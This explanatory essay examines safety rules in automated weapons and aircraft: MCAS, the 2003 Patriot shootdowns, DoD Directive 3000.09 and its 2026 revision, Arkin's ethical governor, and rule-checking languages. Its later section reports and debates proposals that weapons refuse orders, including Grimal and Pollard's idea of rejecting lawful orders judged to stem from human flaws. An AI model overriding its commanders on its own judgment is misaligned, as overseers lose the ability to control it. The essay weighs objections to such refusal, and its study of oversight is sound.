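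Regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed all three safeguards:

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 | MCAS since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor data | Monitors block the recovery | One sensor could trigger it | Compares two sensors and stops if they disagree |
| Authority | A roll and a 5 g pull-up, then control returns | Up to 2.5 degrees of tail movement, again and again | One activation per event |
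| Override | The pilot can override the recovery | Trim switches paused it, and cutout switches also disabled electric trim | Pulling the column is always enough to counter it |

The revised MCAS switches off when its two sensors disagree, because two readings are not enough to determine which sensor is wrong. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A machine whose rule must keep working after a sensor fails would need at least three sensors and a majority vote among them.

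A pilot override is harder to design for Auto GCAS than for MCAS. The Lion Air pilots' sense of the aircraft's attitude was more accurate than the computer's data, so they needed to be able to override MCAS. A disoriented F-16 pilot may be sure that up is down, and could cancel the manoeuvre that would save them. If a learned controller replaces the pilot, designers can reserve the override for a person. But without a fast, working radio link, that person cannot stop a false activation.

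## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the US directive on autonomous weapons

An operator's ability to override a weapon helps only if the operator has a reason to use it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait had about a minute in which they could have held fire. They launched, and the missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to base. Ten days later, another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

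The Patriots' job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but they had no orders to defend against aircraft. Both aircraft were shot down because batteries mistook them for missiles.

### How a returning jet matched the rule

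The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base, at the speed and height that the published procedures required, when the missile struck at 17,938 feet at 2.48 am local time.

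Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification request. Much simplified, the rule was:

```
IF    the flight profile fits an anti-radiation missile
AND   the object does not answer the identification request
THEN  classify it as an anti-radiation missile
```

Once the software had classified an object as such a missile, the rules of engagement, which commanders write for the crew, allowed the battery to fire at it in self-defence. The board found the computer's classification criteria far too broad and the rules of engagement not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

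The criteria were broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Suppose, as an invented example, that one missile dives at 20 to 40 degrees and flies at 600 to 900 metres a second, while another descends at only 3 to 10 degrees and flies at 250 to 400. A rule that covers both must accept a shallow descent at 250 metres a second, and a jet coming in to land can fly like that. If the enemy has only the steep, fast missile, engineers can remove the other from the rule, and the jet no longer matches.

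The board wanted the criteria fitted to the known threat from Iraq. A narrower rule would miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but many friendly aircraft were flying over the battery, and the broad rule put each of them at some risk.

### What a missing reply meant

In the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, a radar sends a signal and the aircraft's equipment replies. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado didn't reply to it. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could not use Mode 1 to identify the aircraft.

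Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any request during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for flying home with broken IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

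A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, but the board concluded only that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. Their absence may have made no difference on this flight, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

A more basic problem is that the rule treated the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. A friendly jet with a dead power supply doesn't reply either, just like a missile. When a rocket's termination unit stops receiving good data, it starts a countdown and cancels it if good data return. A battery that may be under attack can't wait as long, but it could have waited for part of that minute.

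### A minute without a second opinion

One minute is much longer than the three to five seconds a rocket's safety officer needs, and it might have been enough to avoid the shootdown. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew had little reason to delay. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft heading home. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously" because of this limited contact; the crew, not the computer, launched the missile. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had focused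 on generic threats and taught little about Iraq's own weapons or spotting false alarms.

So the human veto was weak, partly because the crew had little time and partly because the computer's symbol and the missing reply both came through the equipment whose classification they were supposed to check. A minute might have been plenty with a working data link, but without one, even two minutes would have helped mainly because the Tornado would have turned by then.

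The evidence on the Tornado therefore points to three separate faults: a badly drawn rule, bad input from the IFF, and a veto that the crew had been trained not to use. Correcting any one of them would probably have saved the aircraft. The rule seems the most serious fault. Equipment will sometimes fail and crews generally do what they were trained to do, so the people who write the criteria have to allow for both. The board did not rank its eight contributory factors, which also included a return route planned without regard to where the Patriots could fire. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

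### The F/A-18 and a thinner record

A Patriot hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 on 2 April as he was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Much less is public about this loss. The Defense Science Board classified its full report, and its public summary notes only that one of the two aircraft was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. The F/A-18 was the one mistaken for a ballistic missile.

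That detail suggests a different fault. A short-range ballistic missile climbs and falls along a steep arc, unlike a returning jet, so the system would confuse the two only if its criteria were extremely loose. A false radar track, with a speed and position that belonged to no real object, seems the likelier cause, and the classification rule may then have been sound. This is an inference, and the Board concedes that the data were often insufficient to determine the exact causes.

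The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" across the force and that crews trusted its software. The Board's summary doesn't give the time this crew had, so nobody can tell from it whether they had a real chance to use their veto.

In another incident, an American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News, the battery had been tracking the fighter by mistake.

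The British report cited "unique circumstances" (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Defense Science Board took nearly the opposite view, noting that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises. It was puzzled that a proper fix had never gained enough support. The second loss, ten days after the first, makes the Board's account more convincing.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Over the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

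This ratio changes how far a crew should trust an alarm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computer recognises every real missile but also raises a false alarm on one friendly flight in 10,000:

| Real missiles | Friendly flights | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 900 | 41,000 | about 4 | less than 0.5% |
| 9 | 41,000 | about 4 | about 31% |

The software is identical in both rows. A crew facing 900 missiles would be right to fire at once, but a crew facing nine that did the same would be wrong nearly a third of the time. If the software raised one false alarm per 1,000 flights, more than four-fifths of the alarms in the second war would be false. In the real war, Patriots wrongly shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 friendly flights. The error was much rarer per observation than per flight. The Board counted about 60 batteries, so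 they could have observed friendly aircraft more than two million times, which is enough for even a very rare error to kill somebody. Two of those observations ended in a wrongful shooting.

In its summary, the Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design, but criticised the poor match between that design and the war in Iraq. It proposed more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. SpaceNews took the Board to mean that the Patriots had too much autonomy, which is a less qualified claim than the Board made.

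### What changed afterwards

The head of RAF Strike Command added two practical measures to the British inquiry's recommendations, both addressing the bad IFF input. Every aircraft should exchange an IFF request and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning should come on for every kind of IFF failure. In May 2004 the ministry reported that it was implementing the recommendations.

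On the American side, the Board called for repairing Mode 4 and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The United States and its allies have since moved to a newer encrypted system, Mode 5. The Board also expected Patriot to evolve by about 2015 into a successor, MEADS, with radars covering every direction and much better links to other units, but in 2011 the United States decided not to buy MEADS. Neither public summary records whether the US Army narrowed the criteria that the Tornado had met.

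### What Directive 3000.09 requires inside the weapon

The Pentagon issued its first general policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

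One purpose of the directive is to make "unintended engagements" less likely. The 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. The downing of the Tornado fits this definition because the Patriot crew meant to hit a missile. The 2012 text lists jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure.

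Three of its requirements work as onboard rules:

- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time that the commander and operator intended. The 2023 edition adds the intended geographic area.
- If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues.
- Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that loses its link must not choose new targets. It may attack only those that an authorised person had already selected.

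Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes. If it finds nothing in that time, it has to stop or request more time. If an enemy is jamming the link, it can't send the request, so it must stop. Without that option it would be stuck, like the survey drone that hovers until its battery is flat. Its designers still have to choose a safe default for what it does after "ending the engagement", such as flying home or destroying itself over open ground.

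The American lost-link rule matters for weapons already in use. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that steers them over the last 500 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers that distance in 20 seconds. Under the rule, it could continue towards the truck its operator had picked, but could not switch to a different truck if the first drove away. To comply, its software must be able to tell the two trucks apart.

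These limits would have done little to protect the Tornado. The engagement was short, the battery was where it was supposed to be, and a crew was in charge. Limits on time and area restrain a weapon that strays or operates for too long, but the Patriot's fault was misidentifying an aircraft. More relevant parts of the directive require realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and new safety tests whenever engineers change the software. Retesting after software changes would still miss the problem of 2003 if the surroundings changed but the software did not.

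### What the directive leaves to people

The directive sets no fixed time limit like the mine protocol's 30 days. Commanders decide how long a weapon may search and how large an area it may cover, so the onboard limits are only as strict as the values someone enters. Commanders must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this does not require a person to approve each shot. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, summarises their duty as appropriate care in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

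The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon either. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, said so and called the new text "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported.

The directive also requires three senior officials to approve less familiar autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need approval again before they enter service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive this review, but not the legal review.

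Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do human-supervised defences that protect bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, if they target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery appears to fit this exemption even in automatic mode. There is a fair case for the exemption, since such systems have existed for decades and a person may be too slow to approve each interception. But the battery that destroyed the Tornado had a supervising crew and fired in defence at what was thought to be a missile. The exemption depends on the kind of weapon, not on the quality of the crew's information.

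### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that.

No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 edition remains the latest known text. The Pentagon may still have met the date, because it has changed related rules without announcing them. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April but did not publicly disclose.

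The memorandum sets the aims of the update but not its wording. AI systems must respect the chain of command and be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum does not specify whether the limits on time, area and lost links will remain.

Another clause of the memorandum requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a supplier from switching off a weapon during a war, but it also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous rule in its system must persuade the government before correcting it. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations'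 introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz links this to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

The administration argues that earlier rules slowed the military while its competitors fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomes the updated policies and the plans to recruit technical staff. Others support a revision for narrower reasons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the existing directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants the directive's definitions updated but not replaced.

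CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend the definition to the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, along with the drone or missile that carries out the strike. The Patriot losses are a good argument for this because the interceptor hit what the crew had aimed it at, but the target had already been misclassified.

Critics doubt the new rules will restrain anything. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, published in October by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Four officials said their project's requirements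 were not aligned with the department's existing principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are separate from Directive 3000.09. Still, continuous monitoring is how an army would discover that a rule was misclassifying aircraft.

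Meanwhile, the pressure for speed is growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September order on counter-drone weapons. The order calls for legal reviews within ten days and forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It does not change the rules for using these weapons. Its effect on safety will depend on whether reviewers count a move to a different battlefield as a material change. Patriot underwent such a change when it faced a sky full of friendly aircraft instead of the expected barrage of missiles.

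The April doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop in that sense, since it decided to fire.

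## The ethical governor for armed robots

The crew of a Patriot battery could veto its computer's decisions, but most of the crew's information came from the same equipment. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype "ethical governor", a software filter that acts as a second check between an armed robot's controller and its actuators. The governor checks each attack order against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks any order that violates them.

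The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine's speed within safe limits. The ethical governor similarly restricts a robot's attacks, but doesn't pick targets or plan routes. It can allow an attack, change the weapon or the release point, or cancel the attack and let the robot carry on with its mission. If it blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible to the planning software, which can then look for another way to do the job.

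### Laws in one memory, orders in another

The prototype keeps the laws of war in "long-term memory", where they stay from one mission to the next. Two authorised people must each approve any change to them (two-key permission). The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into "short-term memory".

This gives the laws of war two of the three features of a constitution. They are harder to amend than the other rules, and a component separate from the controller enforces them. They lack the third feature because they don't govern which mission rules people may add.

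Each rule, or "constraint", is a record with these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type | Whether the rule forbids an attack or requires one |
| Origin | The laws of war or the rules of engagement |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission |
| Short description | A label for people to read |
| Full description | The text of the law or order behind the rule |
| Classification | The legal principle involved, such as proportionality, which helps to order the checks |
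| Logical form | The exact condition that the software tests |

One prohibition protects religious buildings, monuments and other cultural property. Its logical form has two parts:

```
the robot has identified the target
AND the target is near a cultural landmark
```

The software tests the logical form of each rule but does not ensure that it matches the description people read. A lawyer might approve the sentence "do not attack cultural property" without knowing that the program recognises only the landmarks on an old map. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan hold both the person who writes a rule and the person who translates it into code responsible for the result in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a companion paper on the same robot.

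### Four tests before firing

The governor allows an attack only if it passes four tests in order:

1. **Identification.** The robot's perception software assigns the target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty, which must reach a threshold set for the mission. If it falls short, the robot can move to get a better view.
2. **Prohibitions.** No active prohibition may apply.
3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must apply. Without one, the robot holds fire even against a lawful target.
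4. **Collateral damage.** The governor must find a weapon and a release point that keep harm to civilians and their property within an acceptable level.

The third test is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack a legitimate target without an order to attack that kind of target. Arkin and colleagues want a person to have accepted responsibility for every use of force. Before a mission, the operator reads the obligations one by one, ticks a box for each, and then types their name.

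For the fourth test, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which it would destroy the target. It discards any that would break a prohibition and keeps the one that does the least damage. It then compares this damage with the target's "military necessity", a priority from 1 to 5:

| Military necessity | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---:|---|
| 1 | None |
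| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the damage is too high, the governor repeats the search with the next weapon. If no weapon qualifies, it blocks the attack.

### A cemetery and a convoy

The researchers demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

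In one scenario, the drone correctly identifies a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where the mission allows attacks. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, where attacks are prohibited, so the governor blocks the attack. The scenario recreates a real decision by the American military, which declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, according to a 2006 Associated Press report.

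In the other scenario, a convoy has a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The rules oblige the drone to attack enemy convoys, and no prohibition forbids the attack outright. The governor selects a bomb and rejects release points that would damage the hospital or the apartments. It chooses one that spares both buildings but might kill whoever is in the taxi. The convoy's priority allows limited collateral damage, so the attack goes ahead.

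The governor stops searching at the first weapon whose damage is acceptable, so it chooses the bomb without considering an attack with the four Hellfire missiles. The researchers gave the bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and assumed that it could kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. They gave each Hellfire a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. If the four missiles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one destroys the convoy is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, and they might well have spared the taxi. Some commanders would prefer that attack. The governor finds the least harmful way to use the bomb, even though using the missiles might do less harm.

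These scenarios were demonstrations for which the researchers invented the weapon statistics and the table of acceptable damage. They didn't measure how often the governor would make a mistake or compare it with human soldiers. The scenarios show that the logic can produce the intended decisions when its inputs are correct. In a chapter for a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin still called the governor a prototype and thought battlefield use of such technology was "likely a decade or two away".

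### What it means for prohibitions to come first

At the cemetery, the mission's rules required the drone to attack, but the laws of war prohibited the attack. The governor resolves this situational conflict by checking the prohibitions first, and if one applies, the obligations make no difference. Unlike the Mars rover's penalty for steep ground, which a short route could outweigh, a prohibition applies regardless of the target's priority.

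This order also prevents deadlock. The governor's prohibitions all concern attacks, so the robot can always obey them by holding fire. Holding fire is a good safe default for a drone hunting convoys, since missing a convoy is usually tolerable.

But precedence applies only at the moment of the attack. The published design doesn't describe checking a new mission rule against the laws of war when someone loads it. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy convoys on a stretch of road that runs past a hospital, and a weapon released from any possible point would damage the hospital. The drone takes off, finds a convoy and holds fire. The hospital is safe, but the troops who were counting on the attack learn that the order conflicts with the laws of war only when the attack doesn't happen. A check before take-off could have found this conflict using a map.

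The operator might spot such a conflict while reviewing the rules. When Arkin and colleagues tried the cemetery mission on their review software, it displayed both the obligation to fire and the prohibition near cultural property. But the software presents rules one at a time, shows only the prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and doesn't flag conflicts between rules.

A mission setting can also weaken the laws of war without contradicting them. The two-key requirement covers long-term memory, but the certainty threshold is set for each mission. If a planner lowers it from 95% to 60%, every prohibition remains in place and still comes first, but the robot can attack targets identified with much less certainty. The "active" field creates a similar weakness, because the governor does not apply any rule that someone has switched off.

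Precedence also doesn't help when nobody has written the relevant prohibition. An order to attack "any armed group" would include civilian police at a checkpoint. Unless a stored rule protects them, the governor finds no conflict and permits the attack.

### Recognising a soldier who has given up

The rules refer to combatants, hospitals and people who have surrendered, and the governor relies on other software to recognise them. Its designers called accurate target recognition a "major assumption" of their research, though they expected it to become possible.

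Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants, partly because they miss subtle signs of what people intend. Sparrow's *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015) examines soldiers who are trying to surrender. The governor is designed to hold fire in such cases and notify friendly forces to take the soldiers prisoner, but this works only if the robot recognises the surrender. From the air, a man lying down to give himself up may look like a man taking cover.

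The law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants even when the view is poor. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes the basic rule in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires this "at all times".

Arkin replies that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear, whereas a soldier who hesitates may be killed. He also expects robots to have better sensors and to avoid the stress that leads people to ignore evidence against what they already believe. As an example, he cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

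Waiting helps when the robot rates its classification as uncertain, but not when it gives a wrong classification a high certainty score. If a governor had been told that the British Tornado was an anti-radiation missile and that it was obliged to defend the battery, it would probably have approved the shot. Even accurate certainty scores leave considerable risk, because one in ten targets scored at 90% will be misidentified.

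In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, Schmitt (2013) replies to Human Rights Watch that a weapon that can't meet the law's standards is already unlawful, so the group's objection is no reason for a new ban. This is a good argument about what the law permits, but somebody still has to find out whether a particular weapon meets the standards, and two simulated scenes cannot establish that.

### Turning proportionality into a number

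An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The law provides no formula for comparing the two. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, identifies this requirement, called proportionality, as a sticking point in efforts to regulate these weapons because it depends on a commander's judgment.

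People still exercise that judgment when they fill in the governor's table and again when they assign a priority to the target. Raising a target's priority from 4 to 5 changes the permitted damage from medium to high, so that choice could matter more than the whole search for a release point. The priority may also be out of date by the time the drone arrives. If a convoy has already unloaded its ammunition, its old priority may permit civilian deaths that destroying it no longer justifies.

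The table still has some merit. It makes commanders decide, before they are under fire, what they would accept. It also leaves a record that investigators can examine, which a hurried judgment in battle may not.

Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, doubts that the laws of war can be programmed into a machine so easily. A computer command specifies exactly when it applies and what to do. Laws of war are more abstract, vary in how general they are, and may forbid, permit or require something. Soldiers cope with this mostly by intuition. Schieman, who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, adds that even soldiers who break the law usually understand what it demands of them. Arkin accepts much of this difficulty, noting in the UNODA chapter that ethical rules are often vague or in conflict, and that it is often unclear how to resolve the conflict.

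Commanders may not care whether a machine understands the law as long as it complies. Schieman is somewhat sympathetic to this reply, and accepts that everyone in a war might be considerably better off with such machines than with human soldiers. Arkin's case rests on the same comparison, since he wants robots to do better than soldiers who sometimes commit atrocities, but doesn't require perfection. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires error rates for both robots and soldiers.

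### A filter with no conscience

Some lawyers object even to a governor that makes no mistakes. *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), from a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, argues that only people can carry out a state's obligations under the laws of war, and that they must do this through a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind". By that standard, a governor cannot carry out these obligations, because it is a filter that compares true and false statements and has no mind.

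Arkin says robots are unlikely to be moral agents any time soon, and he assigns responsibility to the people who design, deploy and command them. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. Real soldiers can be frightened, exhausted or vengeful, and may not deliberate conscientiously before they shoot.

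Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raise an objection that neither reply answers. They are willing to assume that a machine follows the law better than people do. But the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets without requiring them to, so a soldier can spare someone they could lawfully kill. Machines that always use all the force they are authorized to use would remove that choice.

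This applies directly to the governor. Once its tests are met, there are no further grounds for it to withhold fire, because its rules of engagement state when it must fire. A commander can write fewer obligations, and an operator who is watching can stop an attack, but neither is the same as having a soldier on the spot who sees a frightened conscript and lets him go. How much this matters depends partly on how often soldiers show such mercy, and the argument includes no figure for that.

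### Missions that a computer can check

The governor examines an attack just before it happens. A group led by the US Naval Postgraduate School tries to find problems before the mission begins. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, write a mission as a flow chart that both officers and software can read. Each box is a goal, with up to three exits:

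- "succeed" leads to the next goal
- "fail" is for a failure the vehicle cannot recover from, and often leads to ending the mission
- "constraint" is for a goal that the vehicle can't pursue without breaking an ethical rule

The third exit, for constraints, is separate because a failure and an impending constraint violation need different responses. An underwater vehicle whose sonar has failed should probably go home, while one about to enter a forbidden area may only need to go around it. The constraint exit can also require the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

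The researchers translate the flow chart into a formal language of categories and relationships. A reasoning program then tries to prove that the vehicle is capable of every goal, that no path through the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least one path might reach the goals. The last check could in principle expose the order to bomb the road beside the hospital, if somebody had put the hospital and the bomb's effects into the model.

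That is a large proviso, because the proof takes as true a statement in the model that a given vehicle "can identify" an impending breach of a given rule. The proof can therefore be valid even if the vehicle fails to recognize that a crew is surrendering. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this ability. They also assume that whoever wrote the mission has already resolved any conflicts between ethical priorities.

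The formal language also causes difficulties because it treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If a rule requires every goal to have a next step and an engineer forgets one, the program may infer that an unnamed step exists instead of reporting an error. The researchers are exploring another language that avoids this problem.

In the UNODA chapter, Arkin describes tests of the ethical constraints at sea with two underwater vehicles. During a search, a vehicle had to stay out of forbidden areas and still finish its job. This result is useful, but finding the edge of a forbidden area from the vehicle's own position is far easier than recognising a civilian.

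Every loop in the flow charts must have a time limit, so a vehicle that loses its link cannot wait forever for a commander's answer.

### Whether a weapon should be able to say no

A governor that blocks an attack has in effect refused an order. Arkin and colleagues give "an unequivocal yes" to whether an autonomous weapon may refuse an unethical order. They base this on an analogy with soldiers, who are bound to obey only lawful orders.

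Their design lets people overrule a refusal to fire, but this requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, and the system must notify military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop an attack immediately. The researchers suggest it may be wiser to leave out the power to overrule a refusal, so that the system can err only by not firing.

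The override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Off | Hold fire |
| Hold fire | On | May fire |
| May fire | Off | May fire |
| May fire | On | Hold fire |

An override that reverses the governor's decision is hazardous because that decision can change while the override is on. Suppose an operator sees a school bus near the target and turns the override on to stop the attack. A second later the robot's own sensors detect the bus, and the governor changes its decision to "hold fire". The override, still on, reverses this to "may fire". The two-key requirement should prevent this, but only if the software requires the keys again whenever the governor's decision changes. A stop button that always means "hold fire" would be safer.

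In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard would give machines more power to refuse orders. They imagine a future system that rejects unlawful orders, and also lawful ones that seem to come from human flaws such as revenge or self-preservation. Soldiers' duties to disobey already differ between countries. An American soldier may disobey only an order that is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. Designers would have to choose between such standards.

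Grimal and Pollard compare a weapon's refusal of an order to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides the pilot to correct a mistake. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of the 737 MAX. The comparison therefore also supports the case against refusal, since a weapon that judges its commander's motives from bad data could refuse an order that would have saved lives.

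Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, objects for a different reason. A commander whose weapon blocks an unlawful attack hasn't broken the law, but hasn't chosen to follow it either, because the machine has taken away that choice and with it some of the commander's agency. He accepts that the practical consequences may be the same, and that is surely what matters to civilians near the target. But his objection is also practical, because commanders who expect the weapon to catch unlawful orders may give orders less carefully, and the weapon can catch only what its rules cover.

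The dispute is sharper when a weapon is out of contact. Operators cannot send the two keys to overrule a mistaken refusal, and an enemy who learns the rules could shelter in cemeteries. Operators also cannot order the weapon to stop. The lost-link rule in Directive 3000.09 is a limited form of refusal for this situation, since it keeps some weapons from choosing new targets.

Armies are under pressure to move the other way. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when jamming cuts off their operators, and that British officials are considering whether to stop requiring a human to choose every target. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy describes ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier,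 killing at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the selected area. By his description, the drones could attack only within a set area, like the governor's permitted zone, but had no working way to distinguish between the people inside it.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, it carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself. If they are right, nobody could have called off the attack after launch, and only an onboard rule could have stopped it.

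## Checking new rules for conflicts before they are loaded

The ethical governor finds a conflict between a mission order and the laws of war only when the robot is about to fire. Engineers can often find such a conflict much earlier by giving the old rules and the new one to a program that searches for a situation in which the machine cannot obey them all. The program needs rules in a fixed form, so people or language models have to merge any rules written in free prose.

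SLEEC is a small language for writing rules in a form that can be checked for conflicts. It is named for the "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural" rules it was designed to express. The usual examples are care robots, but its rules refer only to events, readings and time limits, so it suits a probe or a drone just as well.

### When, then, within, unless

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use the example of a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. In plainer words than the original, three of its rules are:

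```
R1  when   a meal is due
    then   tell the user            within 10 minutes
    unless the user is busy, then remind them later

R2  when   the smoke alarm sounds
    then   call for help            within 2 minutes

R3  when   a person is on the floor
    then   call for help            within 4 minutes
    unless the person does not agree,
    then   do not call for help     within 4 minutes
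```

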